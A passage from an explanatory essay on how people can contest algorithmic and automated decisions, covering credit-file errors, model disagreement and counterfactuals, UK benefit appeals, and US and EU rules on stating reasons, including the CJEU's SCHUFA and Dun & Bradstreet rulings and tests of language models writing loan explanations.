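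The experiment can't show whether any of these explanations is better than none, because every participant got one. The researchers thought they would learn little by asking people to judge a decision with no information about it. Each error appeared in only one example. Some participants may have accepted the refusal of the £280,000 earner because they thought it was sensible, and a different example might have produced a different figure from 51%.

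Real applicants face a harder task in some ways than the participants did. The participants had an accurate profile in front of them, while applicants have to remember their own history, and a lender's model may use far more than six facts. Nobody in the experiment had to find documents, write to the bank or wait for a reply. Real applicants want the loan, so they may check more carefully, but they may also be quicker to challenge correct refusals.

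The figure of over 90% reflects what people can do when the lender shows them the false record. If our applicant's letter mentions only "payment history", she has much less information to work with.

### What evidence should change a decision

Someone who rightly suspects that a bank has made an error still needs evidence that would convince the bank. Freiesleben and colleagues investigate what evidence should make a bank reverse a decision if it takes its own standards seriously. They argue that the usual explanations of a model's output aren't enough.

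A decision tree trained on German credit records refused one applicant a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person for a loan of 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help, so an explanation that gives her both results shows that the model is wrong about her application or one close to it. It doesn't show that the refusal was the mistake, though she might take it as proof, because the mistake could equally be the acceptance at 1,382. Since most models make mistakes somewhere, a bank could reasonably decline to reverse its decision on this basis.

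A person has a much stronger challenge if she can prove that the data were wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that, given the right facts, the model makes the decision the lender's standards require. From this they prove that if a person's true facts differ from those on file, and the model would have decided differently with them, the original decision was wrong by the lender's own standards.

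In the credit card experiment, the algorithm refused anyone with one or more debt collection accounts. The applicant with wrong data had none, but the file listed one. With the correct figure, the algorithm would have accepted this applicant, as it did the rightly accepted applicant, whose other details were identical. If one of the accounts listed for the applicant with four belonged to someone else, the lender should correct the file, but the refusal would stand because three accounts are still too many.

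The lender can hardly object to the theorem's assumption, since that would mean saying it doesn't trust its own model. Meeting the two conditions is difficult for the applicant, who has to see the file, prove that an account isn't hers, and find out what the model would do with the corrected facts. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose that lenders show people their data and let them run a limited number of tests on the model.

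### When equally good models disagree

The second kind of evidence is disagreement among models that are equally accurate overall. In the earlier example, four of ten such models would accept our applicant and six would refuse her. At least four must be wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This assumes that the facts on file are right and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

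Freiesleben and colleagues describe two ways such a split can arise. All ten estimates may be close to the bank's threshold, with some just above it and others just below. Or they may be far apart, so that some models rate her as a very safe borrower and others as a very risky one. The second situation is more worrying because it suggests the data contain little information about people like her.

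They count disagreement between models as evidence that can justify reversing a decision, but it seems better suited to justifying a review. The 40% is the chance that a model picked at random is wrong, before anyone knows how it decided. It would be the same if the bank had picked one of the four models that accept her. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal is wrong only if her file supports acceptance, and the split doesn't show whether it does. The split is still a good reason for a person to look at the file again.

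Models can also agree on a wrong decision. If all ten leave out rent, they may all refuse a reliable tenant who could be an excellent borrower. The smaller share is then zero, so the theorem doesn't help her.

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell each person how much a random sample of good models disagreed about her. The lender would build this sample without looking at her details, because otherwise it could pick ten models that happen to agree. The researchers acknowledge that training and checking all these models would cost money.

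### When the model leaves something out

The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that the model didn't use, such as the applicant's rent payments. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a perfect model with extra facts makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than a perfect model without them. But their proof works only if the lender accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, and our bank wants at least ten people to repay for every one who defaults.

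Suppose 1,000 people apply to this bank and 950 of them would repay. The odds of repayment are 19 to one, so the bank accepts them all and is wrong about 50. The bank then learns extra facts and uses them to divide the applicants into 500 people who would all repay and 500 of whom 450 would. The second group's odds are nine to one, just short of the bank's threshold of ten to one, so the bank refuses them and is now wrong about 450 people. The bank is still better off, because its threshold implies that one default is as bad as ten wrongful refusals, but the applicants as a group are not.

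This is a concern for proposals to let lenders collect more data about everyone. It is less of a concern for proposals to let refused applicants submit evidence, because an applicant can't lose a loan by mentioning her rent if the bank has already refused her.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to all these kinds of evidence, since it lets them express their point of view and contest the decision. They admit that companies may have to reveal commercially sensitive information and answer many submissions, but they reply that an organisation that can't support a challenge perhaps shouldn't automate the decision.

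The framework works best when both sides want the same thing. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so an applicant who proves that she will repay also helps the bank. The framework does not specify what should happen when interests conflict, or who should then provide the evidence.

### What a counterfactual explanation can't reveal

Huang and Grote start from the conflict of interest that arises when an institution makes a mistake. The institution may prefer that nobody finds the mistake, because its discovery could reduce trust in the institution or lead to a lawsuit. This is a problem for counterfactual explanations, since an institution can usually choose among many true ones.

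In one example, an employer rejects a man called Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Knowing about the experience would help him apply again, but he needs to know about the role of race to challenge the rejection. Software that generates counterfactuals typically looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, and designers often restrict it to changes that people can actually make. Kenji can't change his race, so a system built to give him advice he can act on would leave out the evidence of discrimination.

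Testing one characteristic at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a woman of colour and still reject her if she were a white woman or a man of colour, but accept her if she were a white man. With five characteristics that each have two values, there are 31 other combinations to test, and each additional characteristic roughly doubles that number.

Even the right counterfactual may not prove a decision wrong without other facts. Suppose Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, had learned that a higher score would have got him a job. He would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the score and that it didn't affect his work. Huang and Grote note that Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might not have had any.

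Some errors come from applying a pattern that holds for most people to someone it doesn't fit. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient, Yaojun, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and people with it tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows how diet, iron, fatigue and his illness are connected, which many patients wouldn't.

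If people could choose their own tests, as Huang and Grote propose, Kenji could ask what would have happened if he were white, and then try something else. This would take the choice of explanation away from the employer and let Kenji use what he knows about his own life. The limit on tests protects both sensitive information and the model, but with ten tests he couldn't check all 31 combinations. He would have to decide whether to start with his strongest suspicion or spread the tests across different kinds of facts.

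A person affected by a decision may not know which facts are worth testing. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows more about her own habits than any doctor but can't tell which one is causing the pain. A good doctor knows what to ask her. Huang and Grote therefore want advisers who know the law, the statistics and earlier cases to help people choose which facts to test.

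The proposal has drawbacks besides the advisers' salaries. People who understand a model can change their details to get a better result without becoming better borrowers, and people who are already well off may be best able to do this. Huang and Grote leave open what level of drawbacks is acceptable. Participants in the credit card experiment couldn't run tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether more of them would have noticed that income was ignored if they could have changed it and seen that the answer stayed the same.

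### Who challenges a decision

Official figures on a UK disability benefit, Personal Independence Payment, show how often people challenge decisions that matter to them. Human case managers make these decisions using a health professional's report, so the figures don't measure how people respond to algorithms. A claimant who disagrees must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

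The table uses the DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), which follows decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. It covers England and Wales.

| | New claims and transfers from an older benefit | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Requests to reconsider, as a share of decisions | 20% | 12% |
| Reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
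| Reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the DWP gave way before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Hearings that the claimant won | 65% | 80% |
| Decisions that claimants appealed | 7% | 4% |

Many claimants had no reason to complain, since 54% of the decisions in the first column gave them an award. But about 1.7 million decisions gave no award, and the DWP received only 710,000 requests to reconsider. Even if every request had come from a refused claimant, most refused claimants would not have made one.

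Many also stopped after the first rejection. Out of every 100 reconsiderations in the first column, 84 left the award unchanged, and at most 34 claimants appealed. So at least 50 people with an unchanged award had not appealed by March 2026, although some may still do so. Those who reached a hearing won about two times in three.

The others would not necessarily have won two in three of their cases, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to continue, and a tribunal may hear evidence that the case manager never had. For the same reason, we can't tell from the figures what share of *wrongly* refused people appeal, which we would need to know to compare appeals with oversight by operators. But the figures allow a rough estimate. If wrongly treated claimants appealed five times as often as claimants in general, which would be 35%, and won 65% of the time, appeals would correct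 about 23% of the errors. Reconsideration would correct more, but a large share of wrong decisions would probably remain.

Interviews help explain why some people don't challenge decisions. Researchers spoke to 37 claimants for the DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), 17 of whom had asked for a reconsideration and 20 who had not. Some of the 20 were satisfied with their award. Others were emotionally exhausted or believed a challenge wouldn't change anything. Some couldn't remember seeing anything in the letter about how to dispute the decision.

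These claimants had received a fairly detailed explanation. The decision letter breaks down the points for each activity, such as preparing food or washing, much as a bank could show the points on a scorecard. One claimant who was awarded nothing said of the reasoning about blood pressure medication, "It doesn't make sense," but didn't ask for a reconsideration. In the credit card experiment, this objection would have counted as a success, because participants only had to click "challenge".

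The people who did challenge their decision were often angry or felt that it had dismissed their experience, especially if they had scored no points. Some had learned about the process from a Facebook group, a charity or a friend. Even claimants who found the letter clear relied on friends, family and charities to understand it and decide what to do next. There were too few interviews to show how common this is, but they fit the argument for giving people advisers as well as explanations.

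Claimants also suggested practical changes that would not require the department to explain anything more. They wanted to make the request online, partly because people with anxiety found phoning stressful, and to receive the form with the decision letter.

Deadlines and money also affect whether people can challenge a decision. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review* compares Personal Independence Payment with its Scottish replacement, Adult Disability Payment. Claimants in England and Wales have one month to ask for a reconsideration, and need a good reason if they are late. In Scotland they have 42 days, and can make a late request up to a year after the decision. If a review has cut or stopped their award, they can also claim Short-term Assistance while they challenge the decision. Personal Independence Payment has no equivalent, so a claimant in England or Wales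 may recognise the error and have the evidence to prove it, but still have to go several months without the money.

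## What credit applicants gain from being told the reasons

US lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit since the 1970s, so credit is the longest-running example of explaining decisions to the people they affect. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, age and other grounds. The duty to state reasons comes from this Act and from Regulation B, the rules that implement it.

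The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explains why lenders must give applicants reasons for their decisions. A lender that has to commit to a reason will find it harder to hide discrimination. An applicant who knows the reason can improve her credit record or get the lender to correct a mistake.

### What the lender must tell her and what it can leave out

A lender has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. So our bank can't just tell its applicant that she scored 125 and needed 160.

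Lenders must also give the real reasons. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender can't leave out a principal reason, and must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. If an applicant passes the scoring system but a loan officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

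A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, but one of the CFPB's examples suggests that our bank should write something more specific than "payment history". A lender that refuses someone because of unpaid or late debts on her credit history must give "delinquent credit obligations" as the reason. An applicant who has always paid on time would know at once that something was wrong, though not which debt the lender meant.

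A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a lender to tell an applicant if it relied on information from outside its own files and her application. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. She may get one list of reasons for the refusal and another for the score, and the CFPB doesn't let a lender substitute the score list for the refusal list. The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers who use credit reports.

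Most importantly, the FCRA lets her see her file and dispute what is in it. Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep these files on consumers nationwide. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) explains that the law entitles people to one free report a year from each company, and that since 2023 the companies have permanently offered free weekly reports.

### How often the files are wrong

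The best measurement still comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, reported to Congress in December 2012. The FTC recruited 1,001 people whose demographics and credit scores resembled the general public's. A study associate helped each person check their credit reports, 2,968 in all, for errors. The FTC encouraged participants to dispute any error that could affect their credit, then compared their old reports and scores with the new ones.

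The table converts the FTC's results into numbers per 1,000 people.

| What happened | People out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their credit score | About 250 |
| Disputed an error and got at least one report changed | 200 |
| Saw their score change as a result | 130 |
| Had an error that may have affected whether they got credit, or on what terms | 50 |

Most corrections made little difference. Only about one person in 20 saw any of their scores change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100. But because almost every adult has a credit file, one in 20 is still a lot of people.

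These figures could be too high, because a company may delete an accurate entry that it can't verify. They could also be too low, because people have little reason to dispute an error that makes them look better, and some won't recognise an error at all.

Later surveys have produced very different numbers. Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their reports in 2024, and 44% of those who managed to found at least one error. For 27%, the error concerned a debt, and many of the others found things like a misspelled name or an old address. But people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. In a nationally representative survey of 2,087 adults in 2023, only 11% of those who had ever checked their report had spotted an error.

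The FTC's participants found more errors in one assisted check than survey respondents remembered finding in all their checks, even though the survey also counted trivial errors. The studies are a decade apart and used different questions, but the study associate's help probably explains part of the gap. If so, the gap is good evidence for giving people advisers.

### What happens when she disputes an entry

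Our applicant can send a dispute, with any evidence she has, to the credit reporting company and to the firm that supplied the entry. The credit reporting company then has 30 days to correct, delete or verify the entry, and can take 15 more if she sends further information.

Consumer Reports says this process relies heavily on an automated system that passes disputes to suppliers and returns their answers. It cites a 2019 National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) report, which found that some suppliers neglected the documents people had sent and relied on their own data. Such a check probably wouldn't help our applicant. The late payments on her file are real, but another customer made them. A supplier that looks up the account will find that the payments were late, as it reported, and may confirm the entry without verifying whose account it is.

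Even strong evidence may not be enough to win a dispute. An employee of a person named Milgram opened a credit card in Milgram's name, ran up tens of thousands of dollars of debt and paid the monthly bills from Milgram's bank accounts. A court convicted the employee of identity theft and fraud. JPMorgan Chase still held Milgram responsible, arguing that the regular payments made it look as if the employee had authority to use the card. In 2023 a federal appeals court sided with the bank. It held that people can sue a supplier of credit information for failing to investigate a dispute reasonably but not for providing false information, and it found Chase's investigation reasonable.

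Another appeals court was more helpful to consumers that year. TransUnion had reported that a woman named Sessa owed almost $20,000 on a car lease, and argued that its report was accurate because it matched what the leasing company had supplied. The court rejected this argument, allowed people to sue over any entry that can be objectively and readily verified, and sent the case back to the lower court.

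In the FTC study, four out of five people who filed disputes got some change to their report. People who complain to the CFPB have had much less success. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2022), the three companies reported giving relief in under 2% of complaints received in 2021, down from 25% in 2019. Their trade association, CDIA, answers that many of these complaints aren't sincere. Its *Credit reporting our obligation to consumers* (2022) cites research in which 45% of submissions seemed to follow a template, which CDIA takes as a sign that credit repair firms were trying to remove accurate but unfavourable entries. In the same research, just under 13% of the complaints that the CFPB classed as disputes led to any change.

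Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) puts the number of complaints to the CFPB that year at 6.6 million, of which about 5.8 million concerned credit or consumer reporting. Jacobs (2026), who analysed the complaint data for the news organisation ProPublica, found that TransUnion was giving relief about half as often by October 2025 as it had before that summer, and that Experian's rate of relief fell from 20% in 2024 to less than 1% in 2025.

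The CFPB blames people who abuse the complaints process, and points out that the three companies together gave non-monetary relief in more cases in 2025 than in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because a company can help more people while helping a smaller share of those who complain. An increase in baseless complaints could also explain TransUnion's figures, since the success rate halves if the number of complaints doubles and all the new ones are baseless. But Experian's rate fell from 20% to 1%, which would take a twentyfold increase, and complaints to the CFPB only doubled. Unless Experian's share of them rose enormously, it must also have started rejecting complaints that it would previously have accepted.

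The CFPB found that people with a dispute on their credit records tended to be younger and have lower credit scores than others, and were more likely to live in areas where most residents are Black or Hispanic. They may have more errors to dispute, or a bad record may give them more reason to look for errors.

### How a lender gets reasons out of a machine-learning model

A lender that uses a points scorecard can find the reasons for a decision by comparing points. Many lenders now use models without a scorecard, such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. To state reasons, these lenders need an attribution method, which divides the model's output among the applicant's characteristics.

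Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, used two common methods on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, an online lender. Their simpler model, a logistic regression, adds up weighted factors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of default, each x is the applicant's value for one characteristic, and each β is that characteristic's weight in the model. A characteristic's contribution is the product βx.

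This looks unambiguous, but as with the scorecard, the order of the reasons depends on the starting point. Suppose the weight is 0.05 for each percentage point of income that goes on debts, and 0.6 for each late payment. An applicant spends 30% of her income on debts and has two late payments. Debts contribute 1.5 and late payments 1.2, so debts are the first reason. But perhaps the average applicant spends 28% on debts and has made half a late payment. Measured from that average, her debts add only 0.1 and her late payments add 0.9, so late payments come first. (The two calculations agree if the lender has rescaled every factor so that its average is zero.)

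For XGBoost, Geng and colleagues used SHAP, a method from game theory. It gives each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's result and a baseline, such as the average prediction, so that the shares add up exactly to that difference. Assigning the shares is difficult because factors can interact. For instance, a short credit record may not count against an applicant on its own, but may count heavily against someone who uses most of her available credit.

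In a simplified example, a lender's model gives a typical applicant a 2% risk of default. Heavy credit use alone raises the risk to 4%. A short credit history alone leaves it at 2%, but the two together raise it to 12%. Late payments always add five percentage points. An applicant with all three has an estimated risk of 17%, and the lender refuses her because its cutoff is 13%.

The lender could measure how much each factor mattered in at least three reasonable ways. It could give a typical applicant one of her characteristics and see how much the risk rises. It could take one characteristic away from her and see how much the risk falls. Or it could use SHAP, which turns the typical applicant into her one characteristic at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Credit use adds two points in the orders where it comes before the short record and ten where it comes after,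 so its average is six.

| Method | Credit use | Short record | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add it to a typical applicant | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Take it away from her | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| SHAP | 6 | 4 | 5 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the method that adds factors lists late payments, then credit use. The method that takes factors away lists credit use, then the short record. SHAP lists credit use, then late payments. All three lists are true, because each method measures something slightly different.

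The choice matters a lot if the late payments belong to someone else. Without them, her risk would be 12% and the lender would accept her. But if the lender chose its reasons by taking factors away, it wouldn't mention the late payments in its letter. That method is good for planning, since it identifies the change that would help her most, but it can leave out the one entry she ought to dispute. With only three factors, the lender could avoid the problem by listing them all. But Geng and colleagues' models used 24, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

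US law doesn't require one particular method. The CFPB accepts the two comparisons with an average described earlier, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. The table suggests that this condition could exclude some methods, but an applicant who sees only her own letter can't check whether the lender's method meets it.

### Language models as explainers

Attribution methods produce numbers that few applicants would understand, so a lender might want a language model to turn them into a letter. Geng and colleagues tested three models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 500 loans. Given the correct ranking of factors and asked to repeat it, the models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, replacing a factor about missed payments in the past two years with one about the past two *months*. The test required only a list, so it doesn't show whether the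 models would stay accurate when writing a letter in full sentences.

The researchers then withheld the ranking. They gave the language models the borrower's details, the estimated risk and whether the borrower had repaid, and asked for the four most important factors. On average, the answers included 6% to 23% of the correct four, depending on the language model and the credit model. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get about 17% right, and half of the pairings of language model and credit model scored lower. Adding two worked examples raised the range to 18% to 52%.

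Newer language models would write better letters, but I doubt that alone would fix the problem. The prompt contained nothing about how the credit model worked, so the language models had to guess from general knowledge of lending. A system that could run the credit model with changed inputs would do better, because it could calculate how much each input contributed to the decision.

Wrong explanations are dangerous because they sound sensible. An applicant who reads in a language model's explanation that her income was too low has no reason to doubt it, even if the credit model barely used her income. A lender that gave her this explanation would also break the law, since its reasons must describe the factors it actually scored.

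### What changed in US law in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give reasons even if their model is too complex for them to identify any. The 2023 circular added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form. If an algorithm refuses people because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't specific enough. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, it probably has to name the type of shop or the goods, not just "purchasing history". The FTC alleged in 2008 that the company CompuCredit had limited people's credit in this way, for using businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

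The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and reduced compliance costs. It also said it was cutting its enforcement to what the law requires, partly because other federal agencies and the states can enforce many of the same laws. It did not rule out reissuing some of the guidance.

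Two other withdrawn documents matter to our applicant. One concerned what counts as a reasonable investigation of a dispute. The other concerned name-only matching, in which a company assigns records to people by name alone. This practice could have put another customer's late payments on her file.

The duty to state reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender still has to disclose the actual reasons, however odd they seem. But applicants have lost a clear official warning to lenders that use opaque models, and a regulator eager to enforce the duty. Their lawyers can still use the old guidance in court, as NCLC (2025) explains.

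NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) describes a further change, which took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the Duke Power effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't reasonably meet as well. A neutral factor now violates the regulation only if the lender intends it as a proxy for something like race or sex. NCLC lists the notices that state reasons among the parts left unchanged.

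In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB defends the change by arguing that the Act's text doesn't mention effects, unlike some other discrimination laws, and that regulators had based the effects test only on congressional reports from the 1970s. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law that already included the test, and has since amended the Act many times without objecting to it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the two sides will file arguments until January 2027. Applicants can still bring claims based on effects under some state laws and, for mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act.

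The new rule makes a truthful reason less useful to people who suspect discrimination. The bank described earlier refused twice as many good payers among recent immigrants, largely because they had short credit records. If the gap also followed national origin, which the Act protects, a refused immigrant whose letter cited "length of record" could have used it to start building a case before the rule. Her lawyer could have asked for figures on other applicants and argued that adding rent payments would predict default just as well. Now the lawyer must show that the bank wanted to exclude people like the applicant, and the letter does little to prove that.

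### The phone contract at €10 a month

European applicants recently gained a right to a fuller explanation through a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile phone company refused the contract to a customer, known in court as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that CK wasn't creditworthy enough. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by Article 15 of the GDPR.

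Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to provide it. Dun & Bradstreet appealed, citing trade secrets, but in October 2019 a federal court held that the firm had neither given CK enough information nor properly explained why it couldn't. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce this ruling. The city refused because it thought the firm had already done enough, although the firm had told CK nothing more. CK challenged the refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 (Case C-203/22).

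The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce the credit profile. CK must be able to understand which personal data the firm used and how it used them. The Court reasoned from the right to contest an automated decision, which people can't use properly without understanding the decision. The ruling largely vindicates Selbst and Powles's reading of the word "meaningful".

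The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because the person couldn't use either. A company must still explain its decision even when its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

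A good answer to our applicant might be: "We recorded several late payments. Without them, you would have had 165 points and passed." She could start a dispute the same day. But the unhelpful counterfactual about her credit use could also comply with the judgment.

Dun & Bradstreet couldn't refuse to explain itself just because it had trade secrets. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this.

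This seems a sensible compromise. It lets the firm keep its formula from competitors without making CK take the firm's word that the information is secret. But the authority or court needs someone who can read a scoring model, and CK has to wait for its decision. CK had won in 2019 but still had no proper explanation more than five years later, when the Court sent the case back to Vienna.

EU law requires a fuller explanation than US law does, but for fewer people. In the US, refused applicants get the reasons, or an offer of them, without having to know about the right, whether a person or a machine made the decision. In the EU case, CK had to ask, and the right that the Court interpreted is limited to solely automated decisions. That right applied to Dun & Bradstreet, even though it hadn't itself refused the contract, because the Court had already held in SCHUFA that a score can count as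 such a decision if another company draws strongly on it.

### What applicants have gained

The clearest benefit is that people can get false records corrected, but most of the evidence for this concerns access to the credit file rather than being told the reasons for a refusal. Participants in the FTC's study hadn't received a refusal letter. They found errors by reading their reports with someone who knew what to look for. A letter also prompts applicants to check their reports when an error is about to harm them.

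Lenders could make a refusal letter much more useful by enclosing the credit-file entries they relied on, since nearly everyone in the FCA's experiment noticed wrong data once they saw it. A bank that relied on a record of late payments already has that record on its screen and would only have to print it. The bank's choice of attribution method would also matter less, because the applicant could see the entry even if the method didn't pick it as a principal reason.

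It is harder to tell whether reasons help people improve their credit, because none of these studies compared applicants who received reasons with similar applicants who didn't. It is plausible that reasons help someone who learns she is using too much of her credit limit, but less plausible that they help someone who reads "length of residence" and can only wait.

Reasons help least when applicants face discrimination, because one letter can't show how a lender treats everyone else. The duty to give reasons may still restrain lenders, even if applicants never see it happen. A lender that must give true reasons has to be able to find them, which gives it a reason not to buy a model that nobody can explain. That pressure probably depends on whether lenders expect anyone to check, and the CFPB has told them it will check less.

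## How a human reviewer can cost the affected person an explanation

The GDPR gives people special rights over decisions made by a machine without meaningful human involvement. If a bank adds a loan officer who really considers each case, its refusals are no longer solely automated, and a refused applicant can lose her right to learn how the system assessed her application.

### One refusal, handled three ways

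Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it applies, the applicant can usually get a human review and contest the decision. Her right to an explanation depends on the same conditions, because Article 15 requires one "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. A bank can explain its other decisions, but this wording doesn't clearly require it to.

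Suppose the bank refuses our applicant because of the other customer's late payments on her file. If the system sends the refusal by itself, she has all these rights. She can find out that the late payments caused the refusal, and someone with the authority to change the decision must review it.

Suppose an officer sees the score and clicks "refuse" fifteen seconds later. The applicant should have the same rights as if no officer were involved, because Europe's data protection authorities don't count a token gesture as human involvement. But the bank can tell her that the decision wasn't automated because an officer reviewed her application, and she has no way of knowing that the review took fifteen seconds.

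In the third version, the officer spends ten minutes on the applicant's file, considers approving the loan despite the score, and refuses because of the late payments. Supporters of human oversight want officers to work like this, but the officer's effort probably takes the decision outside Article 22. The officer also still couldn't tell that the payments belonged to someone else.

| Her rights | No human | Officer clicks through | Officer reconsiders |
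|---|---|---|---|
| See her data and have errors corrected | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Get an explanation under the GDPR | Yes | Yes, but the bank may dispute it | Probably not, unless the score settles almost every case |
| Get a new human review and contest the decision under Article 22 | Yes | Yes, but the bank may dispute it | Probably not, unless the score settles almost every case |
| Get an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Not needed, since the GDPR provides one | Only if the GDPR doesn't provide one | Yes, once the article covers the bank's system |

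She can still ask for her file under the first row, whoever made the decision, which limits what she loses. But she has to think to ask, and then work out which entry mattered. Her file also won't show an error in the bank's logic, such as ignoring her rent payments.

This arrangement would be reasonable if reviewers caught most errors, but the experiments on operators give little reason to expect that. The rule also gives banks an incentive to make the review a formality. At fifteen seconds per refusal, one officer can click through 1,000 in just over four hours, and the bank can then argue that it doesn't have to explain any of them.

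### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder for companies to use this argument. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

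In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision in itself when a lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a bank employee signs the refusal afterwards. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have given her one because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA produces a score.

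The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score. The Court accepted the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this is a finding of fact, so the answer could differ for another lender. Mondaq, a legal news site, also raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. If a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, the score is clearly decisive, but if it refuses only 60, its officers are probably making real decisions. A court would have to settle the cases in between, and the applicant doesn't have the bank's figures.

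Another difficulty for our applicant is that her bank calculates its own score. Part of the Court's reasoning was that when one company produces the score and another uses it, the one using it may lack the information to explain it. Her bank can't claim that. OQ's case didn't raise the question of whether the rule covers internal scores. The Court's broad definition of a decision could still cover an internal score that settles almost every case, and it would be odd if a bank could escape the rule by doing its own scoring.

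The SCHUFA ruling also doesn't help much when a system only selects people for investigation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, gives the example of public bodies that use an algorithm to pick out suspected fraudsters for officials to investigate. Its *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argues that many such combinations of automated selection and human investigation remain outside Article 22, even after the ruling.

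### When the review is only for show

A Dutch case dealt with whether human reviewers had simply approved what software flagged. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. The company argued that its staff had examined the cases, and in 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted this, noting that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone.

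The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber hadn't shown its employees' involvement to be much more than symbolic. For example, Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. The court therefore applied Article 22 and ordered Uber to give drivers information about the decisions.

This approach helps applicants because it makes the company prove that the review was real. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they follow its principles. A bank might have to show how long its officers spend on a file, what they can see beyond the score, and how often they reach a different result. The "four-eyes principle" isn't enough by itself, because both reviewers can refuse an application without thinking about it.

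Courts in other countries don't have to follow the Dutch ruling, and the drivers had to go to court twice to get it. It also helps only people whose reviewer did too little, so our applicant can't use it against the officer who spent ten minutes on her file.

### What Article 86 adds

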